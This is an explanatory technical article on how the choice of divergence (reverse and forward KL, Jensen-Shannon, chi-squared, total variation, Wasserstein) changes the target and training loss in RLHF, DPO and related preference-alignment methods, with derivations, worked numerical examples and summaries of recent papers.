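# How the choice of divergence measure affects preference-based alignment of language models, and what each choice can guarantee

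## What does a divergence measure do when a model is trained on preferences?

Preference-based alignment is a stage of language model training in which people, or other models in their place, compare pairs of responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more responses like the ones they preferred. It usually follows pretraining on a very large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples of good answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the original ChatGPT.

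Nearly every version of this training uses a divergence, a number that measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most RLHF implementations still use a KL term measured from the starting model. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the practice "ubiquitous" and complain that the choices within it, such as which direction of KL to use, are scattered across the literature.

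Divergences apply to language models because a language model defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt x, assigning a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. A model described this way is called a policy, written π. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training, usually one that has already undergone supervised fine-tuning.

### From comparisons to a reward

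The raw material is a set of preference pairs: a prompt, a response that the labeller preferred (y_w, for winner) and a response that the labeller rejected (y_l, for loser). Pairs alone give no score for a single response, so the usual method assumes that a hidden score exists. This is the reward r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model then says how rewards produce choices:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

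Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an equivalent model in which each reward receives independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the response with the higher total wins.

The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, so the absolute level of the reward can never be inferred from the data. Much of the later algebra depends on this invariance.

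Developers estimate the reward by training a second network, the reward model, to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, this stage used about 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert. The preference data are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites a figure that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time.

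### The usual objective and its optimum

The policy that maximises average reward, E_π[r], puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the responses tied for the highest score, and never produces anything else. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Neither a better reward nor a more thorough search for the best policy prevents it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, a model that answered every request for a poem with the same best poem would be a poor model.

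The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π || π_ref), where KL(π || π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

The penalty strength β sets how much distance from the reference model counts against reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the responses, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty is also easy to compute because it doesn't require summing over all possible responses, which probably explains part of its popularity. The training program samples a response from the current policy, looks up its reward, and subtracts β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

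The best policy under this objective has a closed form. Fix a prompt and put both terms under one expectation:

J(π) = E_π[r − β log(π/π_ref)] = −β·E_π[log(π / (π_ref·exp(r/β)))].

The denominator π_ref·exp(r/β) resembles a distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) be its sum, and divide by it:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

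This is a proper distribution. Replacing π_ref·exp(r/β) by Z·π* in the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β·KL(π || π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π || π*), and J reaches its maximum, β log Z(x), exactly when π = π*.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimum π* assigns them probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With β = 0.25, it assigns 0.002, 0.05 and 0.95. In general, the log-odds between two responses under π* equal their log-odds under π_ref plus the reward difference divided by β. Two responses with the same reward therefore keep their reference odds for any β.

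Dividing by β has a large effect when β is small. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out the case of β = 0.001, a commonly used value. A reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. The optimum still gives every response some probability, but in practice it would be indistinguishable from collapse.

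There are now two KL divergences, which are easy to confuse. KL(π || π_ref) is the penalty in the objective, while KL(π || π*), which appears in the result, measures how far π still is from π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference: π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, π* is the posterior, and training is an attempt to approximate that posterior. On this interpretation, an alignment project can fail either by defining the wrong π* or by defining the right one and not reaching it.

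The target distribution π* is the policy that training would reach with unlimited capacity, data and optimisation. Replacing the penalty KL(π || π_ref) with another divergence changes this target, whereas keeping π* and replacing KL(π || π*) with another divergence changes only how training approaches it.

### Training without a reward model

The closed form also leads to a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for π* backwards, for the reward:

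r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, being a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of rewards. Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula for the labeller's choice in terms of the optimal policy and the reference policy alone, and one can fit it to the data directly. The DPO loss is the average over preference pairs of

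−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implied reward. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so every implied reward is zero and every pair contributes a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The steps are larger for pairs in which the rejected response has the higher implied reward.

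If the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is enough data, DPO and the two-stage method have the same target π*. In practice, the DPO loss can fall while both responses become less likely, because it depends only on the difference between their implied rewards. Lambert reports that this tends to happen, with the probability of the rejected response falling further. The logarithm in the loss comes from the KL penalty, and a different penalty replaces it with a different function.

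### The other divergences

Most of the alternatives belong to one family. Take two distributions p and q over responses, and let u = p(y)/q(y) be the density ratio, which says how many times more likely p makes a response than q does. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the generator. The f-divergence is the average of f(u) under q:

D_f(p || q) = E_q[f(p/q)].

If p gives some probability to responses that q never produces, the ratio is infinite there, and this average misses them. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the full definition, which adds f'(∞) times the probability that p gives to those responses, where f'(∞) is the limit of the derivative f'(u) as u goes to infinity.

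Different generators give different divergences. In the table, p is the policy and q is the distribution it is compared with.

| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Derivative f'(u) | f(0) | f'(∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | 0 | ∞ |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | ∞ | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | log 2 | log 2 |
| Total variation | ½·abs(u − 1) | ½ if u > 1, −½ if u < 1 | ½ | ½ |
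| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | u − 1 | ½ | ∞ |

Reverse KL, used in the usual penalty, is KL(p || q), and forward KL is KL(q || p). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint (p + q)/2. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2. The generator in the table, used by both Go and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, gives twice this value. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is also the largest disagreement between p and q about the probability of any event. Chi-squared is half the average squared deviation of u from 1, though Wang and colleagues omit the half. Constant factors don't matter in a penalty, because adjusting β can compensate for them, but they can confuse comparisons of β across papers.

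The table's derivative column, f', gives the rate at which the divergence rises as the policy moves a little more probability onto a response. When the policy makes a response 100 times as likely as the reference policy does, the rate is 99 for chi-squared, 5.6 for reverse KL, 0.68 for Jensen-Shannon in the table's scaling, 0.5 for total variation and −0.01 for forward KL. When the policy makes a response 100 times less likely, the rate is −100 for forward KL, so restoring a little probability reduces the divergence sharply, but only −0.99 for chi-squared. The penalties differ this much even though all of them are zero when the policy matches the reference. f' is called the link function when it is used to turn density ratios into implied rewards.

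Wasserstein distance belongs to another family. It starts from a distance d(y, y′) between responses, such as the number of words that must change to turn y into y′. A plan for turning p into q specifies how much probability to move from each response to each other response. Its total is the amount moved times the distance, summed over all the moves. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that any such plan can achieve.

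One example distinguishes all of these measures. Let p = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and q = (0.5, 0, 0.5) over three responses. Both distributions give response one a probability of 0.5, but p puts the remaining half on response two and q puts it on response three.

KL(p || q) is infinite because p produces response two half the time and q never does. KL(q || p) is infinite because q produces response three half the time and p never does. Chi-squared is also infinite. For Jensen-Shannon, response one contributes f(1) = 0, response two contributes 0.5·f'(∞), and response three contributes 0.5·f(0). These sum to log 2, and the standard Jensen-Shannon value is half of that, or 0.347. Total variation is 0.5. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5·d(2, 3), since the optimal transport plan moves a probability of 0.5 from response two to response three.

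If responses two and three were the same sentence with one comma moved, the Wasserstein distance would shrink almost to zero. Every f-divergence would stay the same, because it depends only on the probabilities of the responses and not on their content. Whether this is a defect depends on whether anyone can define a good distance between responses, which is harder than it sounds.

The KL divergence between two language models of the usual kind is finite on a finite set of responses, because such models give every string some positive probability. If we replace the zeros in the example with one in a million, KL(p || q) drops from infinity to about 6.6, while Jensen-Shannon and total variation barely change. True zeros do arise when a developer writes down a target by hand. Go and colleagues had targets that gave zero probability to every text lacking a certain word. Reverse KL from the policy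 to such a target was infinite, so they could not use it there.

### The two directions of KL

KL is not symmetric, and the two directions respond to different changes in a policy. If a reference policy gives each of two responses half the time and a new policy never gives one of them, the reverse KL, KL(π || π_ref), is log 2, about 0.69, while the forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), is infinite. Reverse KL averages over the new policy's responses, so the missing response adds nothing. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses, and half of those are the missing response. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a forward penalty in training as acting on a policy that gives too little probability to what the reference policy supports, and a reverse penalty as discouraging responses that are unlikely under the reference policy.

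*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that supervised fine-tuning, which maximises the likelihood of example answers, also minimises the expected forward KL from the distribution of those examples to the policy. This is because the expected negative log-likelihood and this KL differ only by the entropy of the data, which training cannot change.

Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering". These descriptions come from cases in which the model is too simple to match its target. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a target that has several peaks. When they fit a single bell curve to it, reverse KL places the curve on one peak and forward KL stretches it across the peaks. When they fit a flexible distribution that can take any shape, both directions of KL recover the target well. *On numerical issues of divergences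 between nearly equal distributions* (2026) states the same condition, that the model family is not expressive enough.

The slogans are also unreliable in preference training because they describe fitting a policy to a fixed target, and people often apply them to penalties. GX-Chen and colleagues show that maximising reward minus a forward-KL penalty towards π_ref does not, in general, give the same updates as a forward-KL fit to any fixed distribution. Fitting π* by forward KL would instead require drawing samples from π* and training on them, as in supervised learning. A reverse-KL penalty towards π_ref does happen to produce a reverse-KL fit to π*, which has probably done a lot to blur the distinction between penalties and fits.

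The names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" are easy to mix up. The convention above puts the policy first in reverse KL and second in forward KL, but a formula such as KL(P || Q) does not show which letter is the policy. Within one chapter of Lambert's book, P is first the new model, which makes KL(P || Q) the reverse KL, and later the target, which makes it the forward KL. Go and colleagues introduce reverse KL as KL(p₂ || p₁), exchanging the arguments of KL(p₁ || p₂), and then list it in their table of generators with the policy first, in p₁'s original position. Both usages are defensible, but a reader who copies a formula from one place and a name from the other will get the wrong divergence. The confusion can also affect working code. GX-Chen and colleagues point to an analysis suggesting that GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, may have estimated forward KL when its designers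 meant to use reverse KL. The safest way to identify the divergence is to check which distribution the average is taken over.

### Four jobs

A paper that announces a new divergence for alignment may be using it for any of four purposes.

A divergence measure may penalize the policy π for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, as in J(π). Training then balances reward against this divergence, so changing the divergence measure changes which policy is optimal.

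A divergence may measure how closely the model's policy π fits a fixed target π*, which is either derived from a reward or specified directly. Go and colleagues explain that if the model can represent the target exactly, every divergence in their family reaches its minimum there. If it cannot, the best attainable policy may depend heavily on the divergence. Even when the model can represent the target, some divergences may be easier to minimize by gradient descent than others.

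A divergence can also define a neighbourhood around the data. If the labellers differ from the people who will eventually use the model, a developer might train for the worst case among all data distributions Q within radius ρ of the collected data P, choosing the policy π that minimises the maximum of E_Q[loss] subject to D(Q, P) ≤ ρ. Here D compares data distributions rather than policies, and the choice of D determines which other populations the developer guards against. If D is KL(Q || P), the neighbourhood contains only distributions that reweight comparisons P could already produce, whereas a Wasserstein neighbourhood also contains distributions with new comparisons that resemble the old ones.

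Finally, a divergence can measure how much preferred and rejected responses differ. This approach treats the preferred responses as samples from one distribution and the rejected responses as samples from another, and trains the model to tell them apart. For suitable losses, how well the model does this gives an estimate of a divergence between the two distributions. Training increases this estimate, whereas it aims to keep a divergence low when the divergence is used as a penalty or a measure of misfit.

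One method can involve more than one divergence. DPO's derivation includes a reverse-KL penalty, which determines the target policy. Its loss is a maximum-likelihood loss on the labellers' choices, so training also minimises a forward KL from the labellers' actual choice probabilities to those the policy implies. Changing either divergence would give a new algorithm, and both new algorithms could be described as "DPO with a different divergence".

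The same ambiguity appears in the two 2023 papers that brought f-divergences into this field. Wang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a Jensen-Shannon penalty, which changed the target policy. Go and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon to measure the distance to targets fixed in advance, including the π* of the ordinary KL penalty. A result about Jensen-Shannon from one paper therefore does not carry over to the other without further argument.

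## Which distribution do people's preferences define, and does the usual penalty aim at it?

If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, perhaps a model should produce A 60% of the time, or perhaps always, since A wins the vote. Deciding between these requires a further assumption that connects choices between pairs to a distribution over responses. Papers on alignment make different assumptions but call each result "the target distribution".

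The simplest target is the softmax of the rewards, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r). In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this policy "preference matching" because, under the Bradley-Terry model, its odds of producing one response rather than another equal the odds that labellers prefer the first to the second. Ordinary RLHF, with its KL penalty, targets π*, the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and normalised. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts instead from an ideal language model and assumes that labellers choose between responses according to the probabilities this model gives those responses.

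*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) uses a rarer definition of the target, the distribution of responses that an annotator preferred. This distribution can depend on which responses the annotator saw. Suppose the annotator prefers A to B 60% of the time, and both responses in each pair come independently from a policy that produces A and B equally often. Half the pairs then contain the same response twice, so A makes up only 55% of the winners.

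### A two-response example

If people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward that is log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than B's. The softmax of these rewards gives A a probability of 60%. The optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by 1.5^(1/β). If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, A gets 60% when β = 1. When β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, about 58, and A gets 98.3%.

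If the reference policy gives A only 20%, A's odds start at 0.25. Training with β = 1 raises them to 0.375, so A ends up with about 27%. Perfect training on a perfect reward therefore yields a model that usually produces the response that most people like less.

The two distortions can cancel. With this reference policy, a β of about 0.23 would bring A to 60%. But the β that works depends on the pair, so no single value corrects every pair.

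Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version for two responses: the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)·p^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer y. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the usual penalty raises the population's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999 to 0.0001.

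### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for a trained model almost ignoring a minority preference. They recognise the effect of a small β but focus on the reference policy. It has had no preference training, so its odds between two responses need not reflect anyone's preferences, but the KL optimum still multiplies those odds into its own. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, but the reference policy gives A only 1% of the pair's probability, the KL optimum at β = 1 gives A 1.5%.

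Such lopsided odds are common. When the same researchers generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B, the reference policy often put nearly all of a pair's probability on one response, while the reward model's choice probabilities were much more even. They suspect that length is the cause, because a response's probability is a product over its tokens and shrinks roughly exponentially as the response grows. If so, "preference collapse" has less to do with minority opinions than the name suggests, since a long answer has a tiny probability as an exact string even if the model often expresses the same view in other words.

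This bias arises even when the reward is perfect, so neither a better reward model nor another f-divergence would remove it. With any f-divergence, the reference probability still multiplies some function of the reward. That function is exponential only for KL, so the other penalties generally don't produce the softmax, even when the reference policy is uniform and β = 1.

To find a penalty that does work, Xiao and colleagues solve for it. Let a prompt have k possible responses with rewards r_i and probabilities π_i, and let training maximise Σ π_i(r_i + R(π_i)) for some unknown function R. At the maximum, with a multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one,

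r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) + λ = 0.

The solution should be the softmax, for which r_i = log π_i + constant. Substituting this gives R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant. The left side is the derivative of πR(π), so integrating and then dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

Neither constant affects training, because C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score and C₂/π always averages to kC₂. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its responses are. Preference matching therefore means maximising reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. The result assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the optimum.

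The same objective is a KL penalty with β = 1 towards the uniform distribution over all strings, which is a terrible reference policy for a language model. The vocabulary of OPT-1.3B, one of the models in the experiments, has 50,272 tokens, which make about 2.5 billion two-token strings. A good response whose reward was 20 higher than that of every such string would be about 485 million times as likely as any one of them, and still less likely than all of them together. In practice the plain method gave OPT-1.3B a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 for ordinary RLHF. (Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token; fluent text usually scores low.)

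Xiao and colleagues' fix is to apply −log π only where the reference probability exceeds a threshold, and to keep the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They prove that the optimum then matches preferences among the responses above the threshold. But their experiments use thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, and hardly any whole response has a probability that high. The code presumably applies the thresholds to individual tokens, a case the theorem does not obviously cover.

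To test the method, they sampled two responses per prompt and measured the KL divergence from the model's relative probabilities for the pair to the reward model's choice probabilities. With β = 1 on Llama-2-7B, the average divergence fell from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57. With β = 0.1 on OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. Both are improvements, but neither result is close to a match. The second is harder to interpret because the experiments divide the reward by β before matching it, which sharpens the target when β = 0.1. The outputs also had lower entropy than those of ordinary RLHF in every setting reported, which is unexpected because the method adds an entropy bonus.

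Slocum and colleagues keep the reference policy but weaken its grip. The KL penalty is a cross-entropy, which penalises responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, minus the policy's entropy. They give the entropy its own weight α and leave β on the cross-entropy, which changes the optimum to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α)·exp(r(y)/α).

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reference policy that gave A 20% now leads to a trained policy that gives A 57%, close to the population's 60%. In the paper's experiments on Mistral-7B, quality fell when α was large, and performance was best between the usual setting (α = β) and the proportional one (α = 1).

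### Alignment as learning a distribution

*Beyond RLHF* objects to the usual objective on different grounds. In most of machine learning, a penalty towards a starting point should fade as data accumulate. If β fades here, the optimum collapses onto the highest-scoring response. If β stays fixed, the reference policy continues to distort the result however much data there is. The paper's way out is to posit a target language model π* and assume that

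P(a beats b) = π*(a)^γ / (π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ), for some γ > 0.

This is a Bradley-Terry model with reward γ log π*. Alignment becomes the ordinary statistical problem of recovering π* from n comparisons, and the paper derives three ways to do it. Preference maximum likelihood minimises −log σ(γ log(π(y_w)/π(y_l))), which is the DPO loss without the reference policy. Preference distillation first trains a reward model, then fits the policy to the choice probabilities it predicts. Reverse-KL minimisation maximises the estimated reward plus γ times the entropy, which is the plain preference-matching objective when γ = 1.

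For the first two methods, the paper proves that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy π̂ satisfies

KL(π* || π̂) ≤ constant · (C/γ²) · log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Doubling the data halves the bound. There are three conditions: π* must be one of the candidates, their implied rewards must be bounded, and the comparisons must cover the responses that matter. The number C expresses the last condition. It is the smallest factor such that, for every candidate, the mean squared error of its implied reward on π*'s responses is at most C times the error on the responses in the data. The hidden constant grows exponentially with the bound on the rewards.

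The reverse-KL method has a bound of log(|Π|/δ)/n + (C′/γ²)·log(|M|/δ)/n, where M is the set of candidate reward models and C′ is the coverage factor for that set. Since M may be much smaller than Π, this bound can be much better, and the paper presents it as the first theoretical confirmation that RLHF tends to outperform DPO. That claim seems too strong, because a smaller upper bound on one method's error does not show that the other method's error is larger. The theorems also leave out the KL penalty towards the reference policy, which the experiments include.

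A more basic problem is that comparisons cannot determine γ. For any γ, a language model proportional to exp(r/γ) explains the labellers' choices equally well. In the two-response example, the ideal model produces A 60% of the time if γ = 1, 69% if γ = 0.5, and 98.3% if γ = 0.1, which is the same figure the KL penalty gave with an even reference policy and β = 0.1. The paper treats γ as a setting for the developer to choose, typically below 1. Its methods do converge to the target, but the developer's choice of γ determines how much that target amplifies the majority.

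*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced essentially the same likelihood loss earlier, and it presents the exponent, α, as a free choice that controls the "softness" of the result. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, every possible comparison has some chance of appearing, and the language model can set each response's probability independently, then the loss has a single minimum at the softmax of r/α. The full method adds a KL penalty, computed on the model's own samples rather than on the responses in the dataset, which shifts the minimum somewhat.

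On Llama-2-7B, *Soft Preference Optimization* beat the supervised model in 61.6% of comparisons, against 59.2% for DPO, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. In *Beyond RLHF*, Pythia-6.9B summaries beat human-written ones 84.0% of the time with the reverse-KL method and 82.0% with RLHF, while preference maximum likelihood scored 59.0% against DPO's 55.6%. But win rates are a poor test of these theories, because a policy that always gave the most popular response could score higher still, and that is the collapse both papers set out to avoid. A small simulation in *Beyond RLHF* provides better evidence. The error of the reverse-KL method kept falling as data grew, while RLHF's levelled off even with the best β for each sample size. The simulation generated its preferences from the paper's own assumption, so it confirms the mathematics but does not show whether people choose that way.

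### When amplifying the majority is right

If 60% of labellers pick the correct answer to a sum and 40% pick a wrong one, nobody wants a model that is wrong 40% of the time. Here each choice is a noisy sign of a single underlying quality, and sharpening the distribution removes the noise, as a majority vote does. Slocum and colleagues make this point about the dataset they train on, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where raters disagree 37% of the time and much of the disagreement is probably random error. Xiao and colleagues likewise ask for preference matching only on prompts without a single correct answer.

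In Slocum and colleagues' mathematics experiments, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. But on hard problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their more diverse model beat DPO by 10% when each had 128 attempts, presumably because it tried more approaches.

So whether 98.3% is a distortion depends on why 40% of people chose B. They may have made a mistake, barely cared, or had a firm and reasonable preference for B. A single comparison from each person cannot distinguish these cases, and the usual penalty treats them alike.

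### Average satisfaction

One could measure how satisfied people are with the responses they get instead of trying to reproduce proportions. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user has a private utility between 0 and 1 for every response. Each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, preferring x to y with probability σ(b(u(x) − u(y))). (The paper writes b as β, but it is unrelated to penalty strength.) A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons.

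They prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2)·(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)).

If a user picks the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, b is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. The proof uses an example in which a small minority love one response and place no value on any other, while a large majority slightly prefer everything else to it. Because the logistic curve flattens at its ends, a strong preference moves the vote less than in proportion to its strength. With the right group sizes, every pair of responses splits 50/50, and no method can find the response that would make people happiest on average.

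Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. It achieves this bound exactly for any reference policy and any limit on the KL divergence from that policy. The proof requires only that the permitted policies form a closed convex set, so the result would also hold with a limit on chi-squared divergence.

RLHF and DPO do worse. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at least about b for large b, and at most the square of the bound above, or 5.5 in the example. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in b. This happens when nearly all comparisons involve one popular response that the reference policy almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but scores the other two responses wrongly, and the policy can really choose only between those two. This case requires the comparisons to come from a very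 different distribution than the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions are the same, which is closer to common practice.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population but not subgroups, so a subgroup can be poorly served even when the average is good. The paper seeks methods that would protect many overlapping groups at once. Nash learning also can't easily be adapted to reproduce the proportions of people's preferences. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no game of this kind achieves exact preference matching if its payoff is a smooth function of the preference probabilities.

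## How does the choice of penalty change the policy that training aims at?

Under the usual KL penalty, the odds of a response grow exponentially with its reward, because KL contains a logarithm and solving for the best policy inverts it. Any other f-divergence replaces the exponential with a different function.

### The optimum for any f-divergence

Fix a prompt. The task is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

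Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y)·f(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the probabilities must sum to one and none may be negative. Assume that f is strictly convex and differentiable, and that the reference policy gives every response some probability. Wang and colleagues solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers: λ for the sum, and a multiplier μ(y) ≥ 0 for each response, which keeps its probability from going below zero. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

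r(y) − β f'(u(y)) − λ + μ(y) = 0, where u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y).

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend Lagrange's method to inequalities, also require μ(y)·π(y) = 0. So μ(y) can be positive only for a response whose probability is zero. For every other response it vanishes, leaving

f'(u) = (r − λ)/β, or equivalently u = (f')⁻¹((r − λ)/β).

Moving a little probability onto a response adds r to the expected reward and β f'(u) to the penalty, per unit of probability moved. At the optimum, the net gain r − β f'(u) equals λ for every response with positive probability. If two of these responses had different net gains, shifting probability from the lower to the higher would improve the policy.

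λ must make the probabilities sum to one. Only one value does, because raising λ lowers every ratio. For reverse KL, (f')⁻¹(s) = exp(s − 1), so λ comes out of the exponential as part of the usual common factor 1/Z. With other penalties, λ stays inside the inverse, and one usually has to find it numerically.

Wang and colleagues first write the general optimum with 1/Z outside the inverse, as for KL, and then replace it with a version that has λ inside. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* that, in the second version, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because λ rises by the same amount. This matters because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward, so a target that depended on that level would be arbitrary. With the normaliser outside, the policy would stay unchanged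 only if the inverse were exponential.

### From the optimum to a training loss

Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β f'(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ(x).

The normaliser λ(x) depends on the prompt and on all the rewards for that prompt, but it is the same number for both responses in a preference pair, so it cancels just as β log Z(x) did for DPO. What remains is the f-DPO loss, the average over preference pairs of

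−log σ( β f'(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β f'(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

Switching penalties in code means changing one function. The implied reward is β log u for reverse KL (the +1 in f' also cancels), −β/u for forward KL and β log(2u/(1 + u)) for Jensen-Shannon. Like DPO, f-DPO doesn't require estimating a normaliser or sampling from the model during training. But the optimal policy depends on f, so f-DPO does not preserve the optimum of DPO, as *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) points out.

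### Why no probability may reach zero

The derivation of the loss dropped μ(y), which is valid only if every response keeps some probability. Wang and colleagues' theorem guarantees this when π_ref(y|x) > 0 for every response and f' is invertible with 0 outside its domain. The reward then equals β f'(π*/π_ref) plus a constant that does not depend on the response.

For these divergences, 0 being outside the domain of f' means that f'(u) falls to −∞ as u approaches 0. Raising a response's probability from zero then reduces the penalty at an infinite initial rate, so no finite difference in reward can make zero probability optimal. Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon meet this condition, as do the α-divergences with α between 0 and 1, a family that runs from reverse KL to forward KL and has the link (1 − u^(−α))/α.

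A chi-squared penalty doesn't guarantee that every response keeps some probability, because its link, u − 1, is only −1 at u = 0. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 4. For any response that keeps some probability, the ratio of its optimal probability to its reference probability is u = 1 + (r − λ)/β. If all three responses kept some probability, λ would be the average reward under the reference policy, which is 0.13. With β = 0.1, the first response's ratio would then be 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, which is impossible. The optimum instead drops that response, λ becomes 0.4, and the probabilities are 0, 0.63 and 0.37.

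The link function now gives the wrong reward. The second response has u = 7 and the first has u = 0, so the implied difference is 0.1·(6 + 1) = 0.7, while the real difference is 1. The missing 0.3 is exactly μ for the dropped response. Under the f-DPO loss, the optimal policy would imply that people prefer the second response to the first 67% of the time, but the true figure is 73%. No policy could fit all the preferences, because that would require a ratio of −0.3, and probability ratios can't be negative.

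Total variation fails more completely because its derivative takes only two values, ½ and −½, so it has no inverse and cannot represent how much better one response is than another. At the optimum, a response loses all its probability to the best response if its reward is more than β below the best response's reward. Otherwise, it keeps its original probability. In the three-response example, the optimal policy is (0, 0.09, 0.91) for β = 3.5 and (0, 0, 1) for β = 1.

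Chi-squared can still be used as a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, although the shortcut of skipping the reward model fails. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, give the optimum for the case with a reward model. A response gets probability zero whenever (r − λ)/β is at or below f'(0), and its probability follows the inverse formula otherwise.

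*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) restores the shortcut by adding the two penalties. The generator is ½(u − 1)² + u log u, with link u + log u. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, and the linear term dominates for large ratios. Multiplying the logarithm by any positive number, however small, would still keep every probability above zero.

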